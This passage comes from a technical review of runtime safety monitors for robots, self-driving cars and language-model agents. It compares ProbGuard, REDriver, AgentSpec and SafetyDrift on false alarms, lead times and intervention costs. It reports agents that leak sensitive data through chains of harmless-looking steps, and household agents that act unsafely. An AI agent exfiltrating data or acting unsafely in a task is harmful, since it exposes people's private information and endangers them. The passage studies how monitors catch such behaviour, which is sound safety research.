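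An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a predictor of agent failures with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On one set of questions, even the least harmful version of the intervention reduced the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%.

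If an intervention rescues a share r of failing runs and spoils a share d of succeeding runs, it raises the success rate only when the agent's failure rate without it is above d / (r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The agent's failure rate was about 89%, and in the full test the largest statistically significant gain in success rate was 2.8 percentage points.

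Two runs with the same risk may also need different responses. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a stronger agent can rescue one run but the other can't be saved. When the predicted risk on simulated household tasks was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving decisions, because it can't separate cases with the same score.

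A controller trained on the results of each possible response made better decisions than one that reacted to the predicted risk. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. The controller that reacted to risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Acting on alarms also makes them harder to score. If an operator stops the cart at each of 100 alarms and it never crosses the limit, the alarm precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, because a prevented violation looks the same as a false alarm in the log. Counting all 100 as false would penalise the monitor for any correct alarms, and a predictor retrained on this log would learn to assign low probabilities of violation to dangerous situations.

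The simplest remedy is to record alarms without acting on them, as Zolfagharian and colleagues did for SMARLA. This is acceptable only if a violation does little harm, for example in a simulator. For a real machine, engineers can copy the situation at the time of the alarm into a simulation and run it from that point, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Replay goes further by restoring the same moment several times and trying a different response each time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robot arms and generated 128,340 continuations. In all 3,000 preliminary checks, the robot's joints moved exactly the same way in the restored run as in the original.

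One robot control model failed in 66 runs, which an ordinary log would show only as failures. But 14 of those runs contained a moment from which continuing would have had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement as a second option raised the number to 34.

They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the robot has made no progress for some time. The unit of cost is one restart, and a typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 restarts. In 1,000 runs, the calculation is as follows:

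1. About 137 runs fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them.
2. Each catch saves 87 steps of wasted time, worth about 0.09 restarts, so the total saving is about 10.8.
3. Each false alarm costs about 1.24 restarts, for the restart itself and for repeating the task.
4. The monitor can therefore afford about 9 false alarms in 863 successful runs, or 1%.

The detector's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could have a false alarm rate of at most 2.0% to 3.3% before it did more harm than good, depending on the control model and the timing of the false alarms. These limits are strict because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, which does little harm. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

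### When the system or its surroundings change

A predictor's probabilities and false alarm rate depend on the conditions in which engineers measured them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a learned monitor's threshold for a false alarm rate of 5%, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks that were new to the monitor.

Mao and colleagues tested the part of their monitor that classifies images as safe or unsafe. On normal images of the racing car, it misclassified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe. On 500 forecast images that looked very different from its training data, it made this error in 53% of cases. Adjusting the model to the new images without new labels reduced this to 7%. For the small physical car, the error rate rose less, from 2.7% to 18%, and the adjustment halved it.

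A simple correction is enough if only the frequency of violations changes, while unsafe cases look the same as before and so do safe ones. In *NEXUS* (2026), recalibrating a risk score for AI agents' plans on a synthetic benchmark of 428 cases made its calibration error about 6.5 times smaller. But the designers of such a benchmark choose how many cases are unsafe, so the proportion may differ in real use. Suppose half of the cases in a benchmark are unsafe, but only 1 in 1,000 is in real use. A calibrated output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 on the benchmark. The prior odds of an unsafe case fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a risk of about 0.9%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes an equivalent method, which moves the decision threshold instead of correcting the probability.

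An exact rule doesn't need this kind of correction. If someone makes the cart heavier or changes how it is controlled, 2.5 units is still outside the limit of 2.4, and "violated" is still the correct output as long as the checker receives the correct position. If the position sensor counts wheel turns and the wheels start to slip, the checker may receive 2.3 when the cart is at 2.5. The rule may also stop being useful, for example if the owner shortens the track to 2.2 units on each side.

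A margin alarm has only part of this protection. Its margin of 0.5 units still means the same thing, but a faster cart covers that distance in fewer steps, so the lead time shrinks. The false alarm rate may also change if safe runs now come closer to the limit. After any such change, engineers have to measure the lead time and false alarm rate again on new runs, as they would for a predictor.

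## What have direct comparisons found?

Two studies come close to the comparison missing from the SMARLA tests. The ProbGuard paper compares a violation predictor with a margin-based monitor on simulated car journeys and with written rules on household tasks. The SafetyDrift paper compares a predictor of data leaks by language-model agents with keyword rules and with language models that judge each action.

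### States built from a rule

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun published Pro2Guard in 2025, then revised it and renamed it ProbGuard in 2026. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain but takes its states from the written requirement. The kitchen rule, for example, contains three conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each is true or false, so there are at most 2³ = 8 states. The engineer also excludes states and moves that make no sense, such as a broken cup becoming whole again.

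ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs, and can add a small number to the count of every allowed move in case the runs don't include some of them. Suppose three moves are allowed from a state, and the robot made the same one all nine times it was there. Adding 1 to each count gives 10, 1 and 1, so each unseen move gets a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero.

During a run, ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it intervenes when the predicted probability of a violation exceeds 70%, and with a threshold of 0.7, when it exceeds 30%. Higher thresholds give earlier warnings but more false alarms. For driving rules with time limits, ProbGuard also runs an automaton for the rule alongside the chain, as in the product construction.

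Building the states from the rule makes the predictions easy to explain, but situations with different risks can end up in the same state. With only the three kitchen conditions, a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so both get the same predicted risk even though the second has much less time to get back. A simple countdown would distinguish the two cases. The developers acknowledge that too coarse a list of conditions can leave out some of the relevant history.

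### Thirty runs per scenario

The developers learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They also calculated how many runs they would need to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the driving scenarios, they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to meet a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once.

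With 30 runs, ProbGuard's probabilities therefore have no such guarantee. If half of all runs end in a violation, an estimate from 30 independent runs has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The estimate could easily be 35% or 65%, and if the alarm threshold were between those values, whether the monitor raised an alarm would depend on chance.

The driving chains also give a probability of zero to any dangerous move absent from the 30 runs, because the developers left out the added counts. A simulated car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps, and with moves between states this rare, the guarantee would require an impractical number of runs if the added counts were included.

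ProbGuard presents the guarantee as a standard for formal certification and argues that the monitor is useful with far less data than the guarantee requires. That is reasonable for a warning system, but the evidence for ProbGuard then has to come from its test results.

### Fewer hazards and fewer finished tasks

In the household tests, a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, carried out tasks that could go wrong, for example if it put metal in a microwave. When the risk was high, ProbGuard either stopped the robot or warned the language model of the risk and prompted it to reconsider its plan. A run could count as both unsafe and complete if the robot reached its goal in a dangerous way.

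| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs, but the robot then completed only about one task in ten. Any monitor that stops robots often enough will reduce accidents, so a useful comparison is a monitor that stops them at random. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard kept about a third of the completed tasks and left 5.2% of runs unsafe. Cancelling two thirds of runs at random would have kept about as many tasks but left around 14% of runs unsafe, so the predictions helped to choose which runs to stop.

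Asking the model to reconsider was a better compromise. It prevented about two thirds of unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. The true loss may be smaller than the one in the table, because some of the lost tasks would have ended unsafely.

The revised study also compares ProbGuard with the rule checker AgentSpec. It reports that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, but does not report how many unsafe runs remained with each system. Token savings are weak evidence of better monitoring, because a monitor that stops a run early saves tokens whether or not the run was dangerous.

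The first version of the study did report the unsafe runs. AgentSpec reduced them from 40.6% to 19.8% and left the completion rate unchanged at 59.4%. ProbGuard's stop response at 0.5 left about as many unsafe runs, 21.4%, but only 41.1% of tasks were completed. Its reconsider response left 5.7 percentage points fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec, but it also completed 11.6 points fewer tasks. An owner who cares most about preventing accidents might accept that tradeoff, but it doesn't make the predictor clearly better.

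A rule checker's performance also depends on its rules. AgentSpec prevented every dangerous household task in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so the remaining 19.8% may reflect gaps in the rules used for the ProbGuard study more than a limit of rule checking. But the two studies define an unsafe run differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### A margin alarm on the car's own plan

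The driving tests compared ProbGuard with *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), a different kind of monitor that calculates margins for traffic laws. Poskitt and Jun Sun worked on both systems. REDriver works with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

Apollo regularly plans where the car will be over the next few seconds and predicts what other road users and traffic lights will do. REDriver calculates the margin of this plan as well as the car's movements so far, so it can respond to a violation several seconds away without learning from earlier runs or estimating a probability.

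In one example, the car is approaching a traffic light that will turn red in 8 seconds. The law requires it to stop if it comes within 2 metres of the stop line on red. Apollo's plan would take it 0.75 metres past the line by then. REDriver works through the plan from the beginning:

| Time in the plan | Distance to stop line | Margin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 44.00 m | 42.00 |
| 2 seconds | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
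| 4 seconds | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 seconds | 8.15 m | 6.15 |

With an alarm threshold of 10, REDriver finds the first problem at 6 seconds. It then calculates how strongly each quantity in the plan affects the margin and changes the one with the greatest effect, which here is the distance to the stop line. The margin is 3.85 too small, and REDriver estimates that each extra metre of distance adds 0.5 to the margin, so it moves the planned position back by 3.85 / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. Apollo's control software then tries to follow the changed plan.

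The threshold of 10 is only for illustration. Sun and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 1.2 on situations where Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic laws. Some of these violations came from too much caution, such as waiting at a green light when the car had room to pass. REDriver's checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average, while ProbGuard's took about 100 milliseconds in its driving tests. ProbGuard's developers consider that fast enough if the monitor runs once or twice a second.

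### Warning times on seven drives

The ProbGuard study compared ProbGuard with REDriver in seven driving scenarios. Two involved collisions, four traffic-light violations, and one a congested junction. The study tested ProbGuard at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and REDriver at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the thresholds used in REDriver's own experiments.

ProbGuard's lead times were up to 15.84 seconds at the threshold of 0.3 and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter settings. The developers also ran ProbGuard on safe drives, including pedestrian crossings, lane changes and encounters with motorcycles. These tests make the longer lead times much less impressive:

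| ProbGuard's threshold | Violation probability that triggers an alarm | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 | above 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | above 30% | 100% |

The warning of 38.66 seconds came at a setting where at least three quarters of the safe drives triggered a false alarm.

One of the collision scenarios, a difficult left turn, shows how the rate can rise so abruptly. ProbGuard estimates a collision risk of 47% when the car is almost stationary with no priority traffic ahead, 42% when it is moving with no priority traffic ahead, and 57% when it is moving with priority traffic ahead. All three states trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.7, only the last does at 0.5, and none does at 0.3. A small change in the threshold can therefore switch the alarm on or off for a whole class of situations.

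The developers describe these risk estimates as well calibrated, but a higher estimate when a vehicle with priority is ahead doesn't show that they are. With 30 runs per scenario, a difference of a few percentage points between two states could be due to chance.

Only the threshold of 0.3 gives ProbGuard a useful false alarm rate, so it is the setting to compare with REDriver. At REDriver's highest threshold, 1.2, the results across the seven scenarios were mixed:

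| Which monitor warned earlier? | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| REDriver | 3 |
| ProbGuard | 2 |
| Tie | 2 |

The results are close, but they aren't compared at equal false alarm rates, and the study gives no such rate for REDriver. REDriver's own experiments don't measure one on safe drives either, but they show how often it changed Apollo's plans and how often the car then obeyed the law. In this table, "passed" is the number of drives out of 100 that obeyed the traffic-light law, and "changed" is the share of plans that REDriver altered in successful drives.

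| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 passed | 95 passed, 4% changed | 96 passed, 7% changed | 81 passed, 17% changed |
| Single-direction | 18 passed | 89 passed, 3% changed | 93 passed, 3% changed | 24 passed, 41% changed |
| T-junction | 45 passed | 49 passed, 9% changed | 51 passed, 8% changed | 39 passed, 52% changed |

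At the single-direction junction, the number of drives that passed fell from 96 of 100 to 35 when the threshold rose from 0.9 to 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid plans have a margin of exactly 1, so a threshold of 1 or more makes REDriver alter plans that were fine, which they call overcompensating. At the T-junction, REDriver with a threshold of 1.2 did worse than no monitor.

Many of REDriver's interventions at 1.2 were therefore probably false alarms. The shares of changed plans can't be converted into a false alarm rate per safe drive, because they count individual plans on drives chosen to provoke violations. But they make it likely that REDriver's three earlier warnings came with many false alarms. That favours ProbGuard, which warned earlier in two scenarios, tied in two, and raised no false alarms in its own test.

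The 0% false alarm rate is stronger evidence if it comes from many safe drives. Those drives covered six kinds of situation and four properties. The 75% can't be a share of six, because 75% of six isn't a whole number, but it could be three of the four properties or a share of a larger number of drives. If there were only four independent cases, a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 50% would still have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms.

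The lead times also need confirmation, because the study's first and revised versions give the same figure at very different alarm thresholds. The first version reported a warning of exactly 15.84 seconds for an alarm at a predicted violation probability of 30%, and no advance warning in the same scenario at 70%. In the revised version, 15.84 seconds is the longest lead time at a threshold of 0.3, which requires the violation probability to exceed 70%. The developers may have changed the model between versions.

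The developers also criticise REDriver for mixing units, because a threshold of 0.4 means different things for different laws. At that threshold, REDriver gave no advance warning in two of the seven scenarios. Mixed units are inconvenient for engineers, but they don't prevent a fair test. Each law could have its own threshold, chosen by running REDriver on safe drives and adjusting the threshold until REDriver's false alarm rate matched ProbGuard's.

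Even then, the two monitors would use different information, because REDriver receives Apollo's planned trajectory and ProbGuard learns from 30 earlier runs of the same scenario. Researchers could reduce this difference by including a description of the planned trajectory in ProbGuard's state, or by using the same 30 runs to set REDriver's thresholds.

### When does an AI agent leak data?

A data leak usually happens in a single action, such as sending an email. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such leaks several actions in advance. They focused on agents that take a series of steps that are harmless individually but together lead to a violation.

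SafetyDrift tracks three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials
- the most powerful tool it has used so far, on a scale of reading, writing files, running code and using the network
- whether its latest action is fully, partly or not at all reversible

There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Only the first two define a violation. The first applies to credentials, and the second applies to sensitive data or anything above it, including credentials, so the second covers both cases. Under the second rule, a violation has occurred if the agent has accessed such data, has used the network and takes an irreversible action.

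Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send it to someone outside the company:

| Step | Action | Most sensitive data so far | Most powerful tool so far | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads an internal report | internal | reading | safe |
| 2 | Reads customers' emails | sensitive | reading | mild |
| 3 | Saves a summary to a file | sensitive | writing files | mild |
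| 4 | Emails the summary | sensitive | network | violated |

The rule is simple enough for a compliance checker, which would only have to store the highest data level and the highest tool level so far. But it is also crude, because SafetyDrift can't detect whether the agent removed the customers' details before sending the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the violations in their data may therefore have been harmless.

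The rule can also count a violation wrongly because it ignores whether the agent used the network before or after reading sensitive data. Suppose an agent downloads a public web page, then reads customer records, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. The rule counts a violation because the agent has accessed sensitive data and used the network, and its latest action is irreversible, even though no data left the company.

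### From a transition matrix to a five-step risk

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten each in communication, data handling, system administration and code debugging. An agent based on Claude Sonnet carried them out in a simulated environment, about nine times each. The 357 runs averaged about eight steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a smaller language model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest.

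They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often the agent moved from one risk level to another in a single step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

In this data, an agent never returned to a lower level. Elevated and critical also have the same 7% chance of a violation at each step, so the calculation can treat them as one level. Let e(h) be the chance of a violation within h steps from that combined level, and m(h) the chance from mild:

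e(h) = 1 − 0.93ʰ

m(h) = 0.13 + 0.74 × m(h−1) + 0.13 × e(h−1)

The second formula works like those for the cart's chain.

| Horizon in steps | From elevated or critical | From mild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 45.4% |

The calculation for the last step is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.393 + 0.13 × 0.252 = 0.454, or 45.4%. The paper gives 46.3% because it uses unrounded probabilities.

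An agent at the mild level appears more likely to leak data than one at the critical level, which looks wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the matrix mixes different kinds of task. Agents at the mild level were often working on communication tasks, which usually ended in a violation soon afterwards, while those at the critical level were spread across all four types of task.

They therefore fitted a separate matrix for each type of task. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% from the mild level and 97% from the elevated level. From every level, the chance was between 56% and 67% in data handling and below 5% in the two technical categories. The predicted risk thus depends much more on the type of task than on the agent's current level.

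The model also implies that any agent that runs forever will eventually cause a violation, because the agent can't return to a lower level and faces some risk at each step. But real tasks end, and only 6 of the 157 runs in the technical categories broke the rule.

### SafetyDrift against keywords and judges

At each step, the monitor receives the agent's proposed action, updates the risk level and looks up the probability of a violation within the horizon for that type of task. It raises an alarm if the probability is above a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which broke the rule.

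The comparison included three other monitors. The first searches for dangerous actions, such as sending an email or running code with sensitive data. The second asks Claude Haiku whether each action is a violation, without showing it the earlier ones. The third also asks Claude Haiku but shows it the three most recent actions.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
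| Model judge, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model judge, three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift did better on both measures, and its average lead time was 3.7 steps, about 1.8 times that of the model judge. It also took less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the judges. The test was small, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 83% to 99% for SafetyDrift and 42% to 72% for the better judge.

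The comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction, because SafetyDrift also had more information than the judges. It had the type of task and a record of the whole run. The first judge was given one action and the other a few, and neither had the violation rates for each type of task. The judges also had a different question to answer. They decided whether an action was a violation, while SafetyDrift estimated whether a violation would follow. A fairer test would give a judge the full history, the type of task and the written rule, and ask it for the probability of a violation within the same horizon.

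The keyword monitor was also a weak baseline. It flags every use of the network, including harmless ones, so more than half of the safe runs triggered an alarm.

### The missing rule checker

None of the baselines was a compliance checker for SafetyDrift's own definition of a violation. Such a checker would be easy to build, because SafetyDrift already calculates the data level, tool level and reversibility of each proposed action. The checker would only have to block any action that would change the risk level to "violated".

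Given the same labels, this checker would catch all 38 violations in the test and raise no alarm in the 34 safe runs. That is true by construction, as on Cart-Pole, but here the result would be useful because the checker, like AgentSpec, checks the email before the agent sends it.

The study's way of counting detections would probably hide this advantage. A violation requires the agent to have used the network, so the keyword monitor should raise an alarm by the time the violation occurs. Yet its detection rate was only 44.7%, which Dhodapkar and Pishori explain by saying that its alarms often came too late. This suggests that they counted an alarm only if it came before the violating step. An exact checker would then score 0%, even though it could stop every leak.

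Earlier warnings can still be useful. If the monitor alerts the user when the agent first reads customer records, the user can tell the agent to work with anonymous data instead. If the checker blocks the agent's email only at the last step, the whole run may be wasted. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare how many tasks agents complete safely with each monitor. The SafetyDrift tests couldn't make this comparison because they used recorded runs.

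### An alarm based only on the type of task

An even simpler baseline raises doubts about how much the per-step predictions add. It ignores everything the agent does and raises an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task. The results follow from the number of runs and violations in each category:

| Type of task | Violations | Safe runs | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 0 | always |
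| Data handling | 80 | 20 | always |
| System administration | 4 | 86 | never |
| Code debugging | 2 | 65 | never |
| Total | 186 | 171 | |

This baseline detects 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raises a false alarm in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift had a detection rate of 94.7% and a false alarm rate of 11.8%. The baseline needs no Markov chain, risk levels or information about the agent's actions, and it raises any alarm before the first step.

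The baseline's figures cover all 357 runs, including those used to train SafetyDrift, while SafetyDrift's figures cover only the 72 test runs. The categories to flag were also chosen using a table that includes the test runs. However, the training runs alone would have led to the same choice, because the researchers split the data so that both parts had similar shares of each category and outcome.

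That division also allows an estimate of the baseline's results on the test runs. A fifth of the runs would include about 20 violations in communication tasks, 16 in data handling and 2 in the technical categories, along with about 4 safe data-handling runs. The baseline would then catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as SafetyDrift.

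SafetyDrift's probabilities make it plausible that it raised alarms in the same runs, but the match doesn't prove this. With a threshold of 50%, for example, it would raise an alarm at every level in data handling and at no level in the technical categories. In 19 runs with a second language model, Claude Haiku, all of the communication tasks ended in a violation and none of the technical ones did, which also suggests that the task matters most.

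SafetyDrift's high detection rate is weak evidence for per-step prediction, because most of it could come from knowing which tasks require the agent to send sensitive data. That information could also explain why SafetyDrift did better than the keyword rules and the judges, which didn't receive it.

The per-step predictions may still help with timing. An alarm at the start of every communication task would interrupt the user before the agent had accessed any sensitive data, while SafetyDrift usually doesn't warn until the mild level. That could make its warnings more specific, because the user can see which data the agent has just read. But the average lead time of 3.7 steps doesn't measure this benefit, and the baseline would have a longer lead time.

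Comparing runs within one type of task would show whether the predictions distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, but in this study only data handling has enough of both. The communication tasks include no safe runs, and the technical categories include only six violations. The test set probably contains only four safe data-handling runs. If SafetyDrift raised an alarm in all four, it did not separate safe from unsafe runs within that category.

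Even a good result there might not carry over to new tasks. The researchers split the data by run, and each task had about nine runs, so most test runs probably repeated tasks from the training data. A stronger test would hold out whole tasks and use variants in which the same request can end safely or unsafely, depending on what the agent does. The category-only alarm would treat every variant alike, so any advantage SafetyDrift had over it would have to come from observing the agent's actions.
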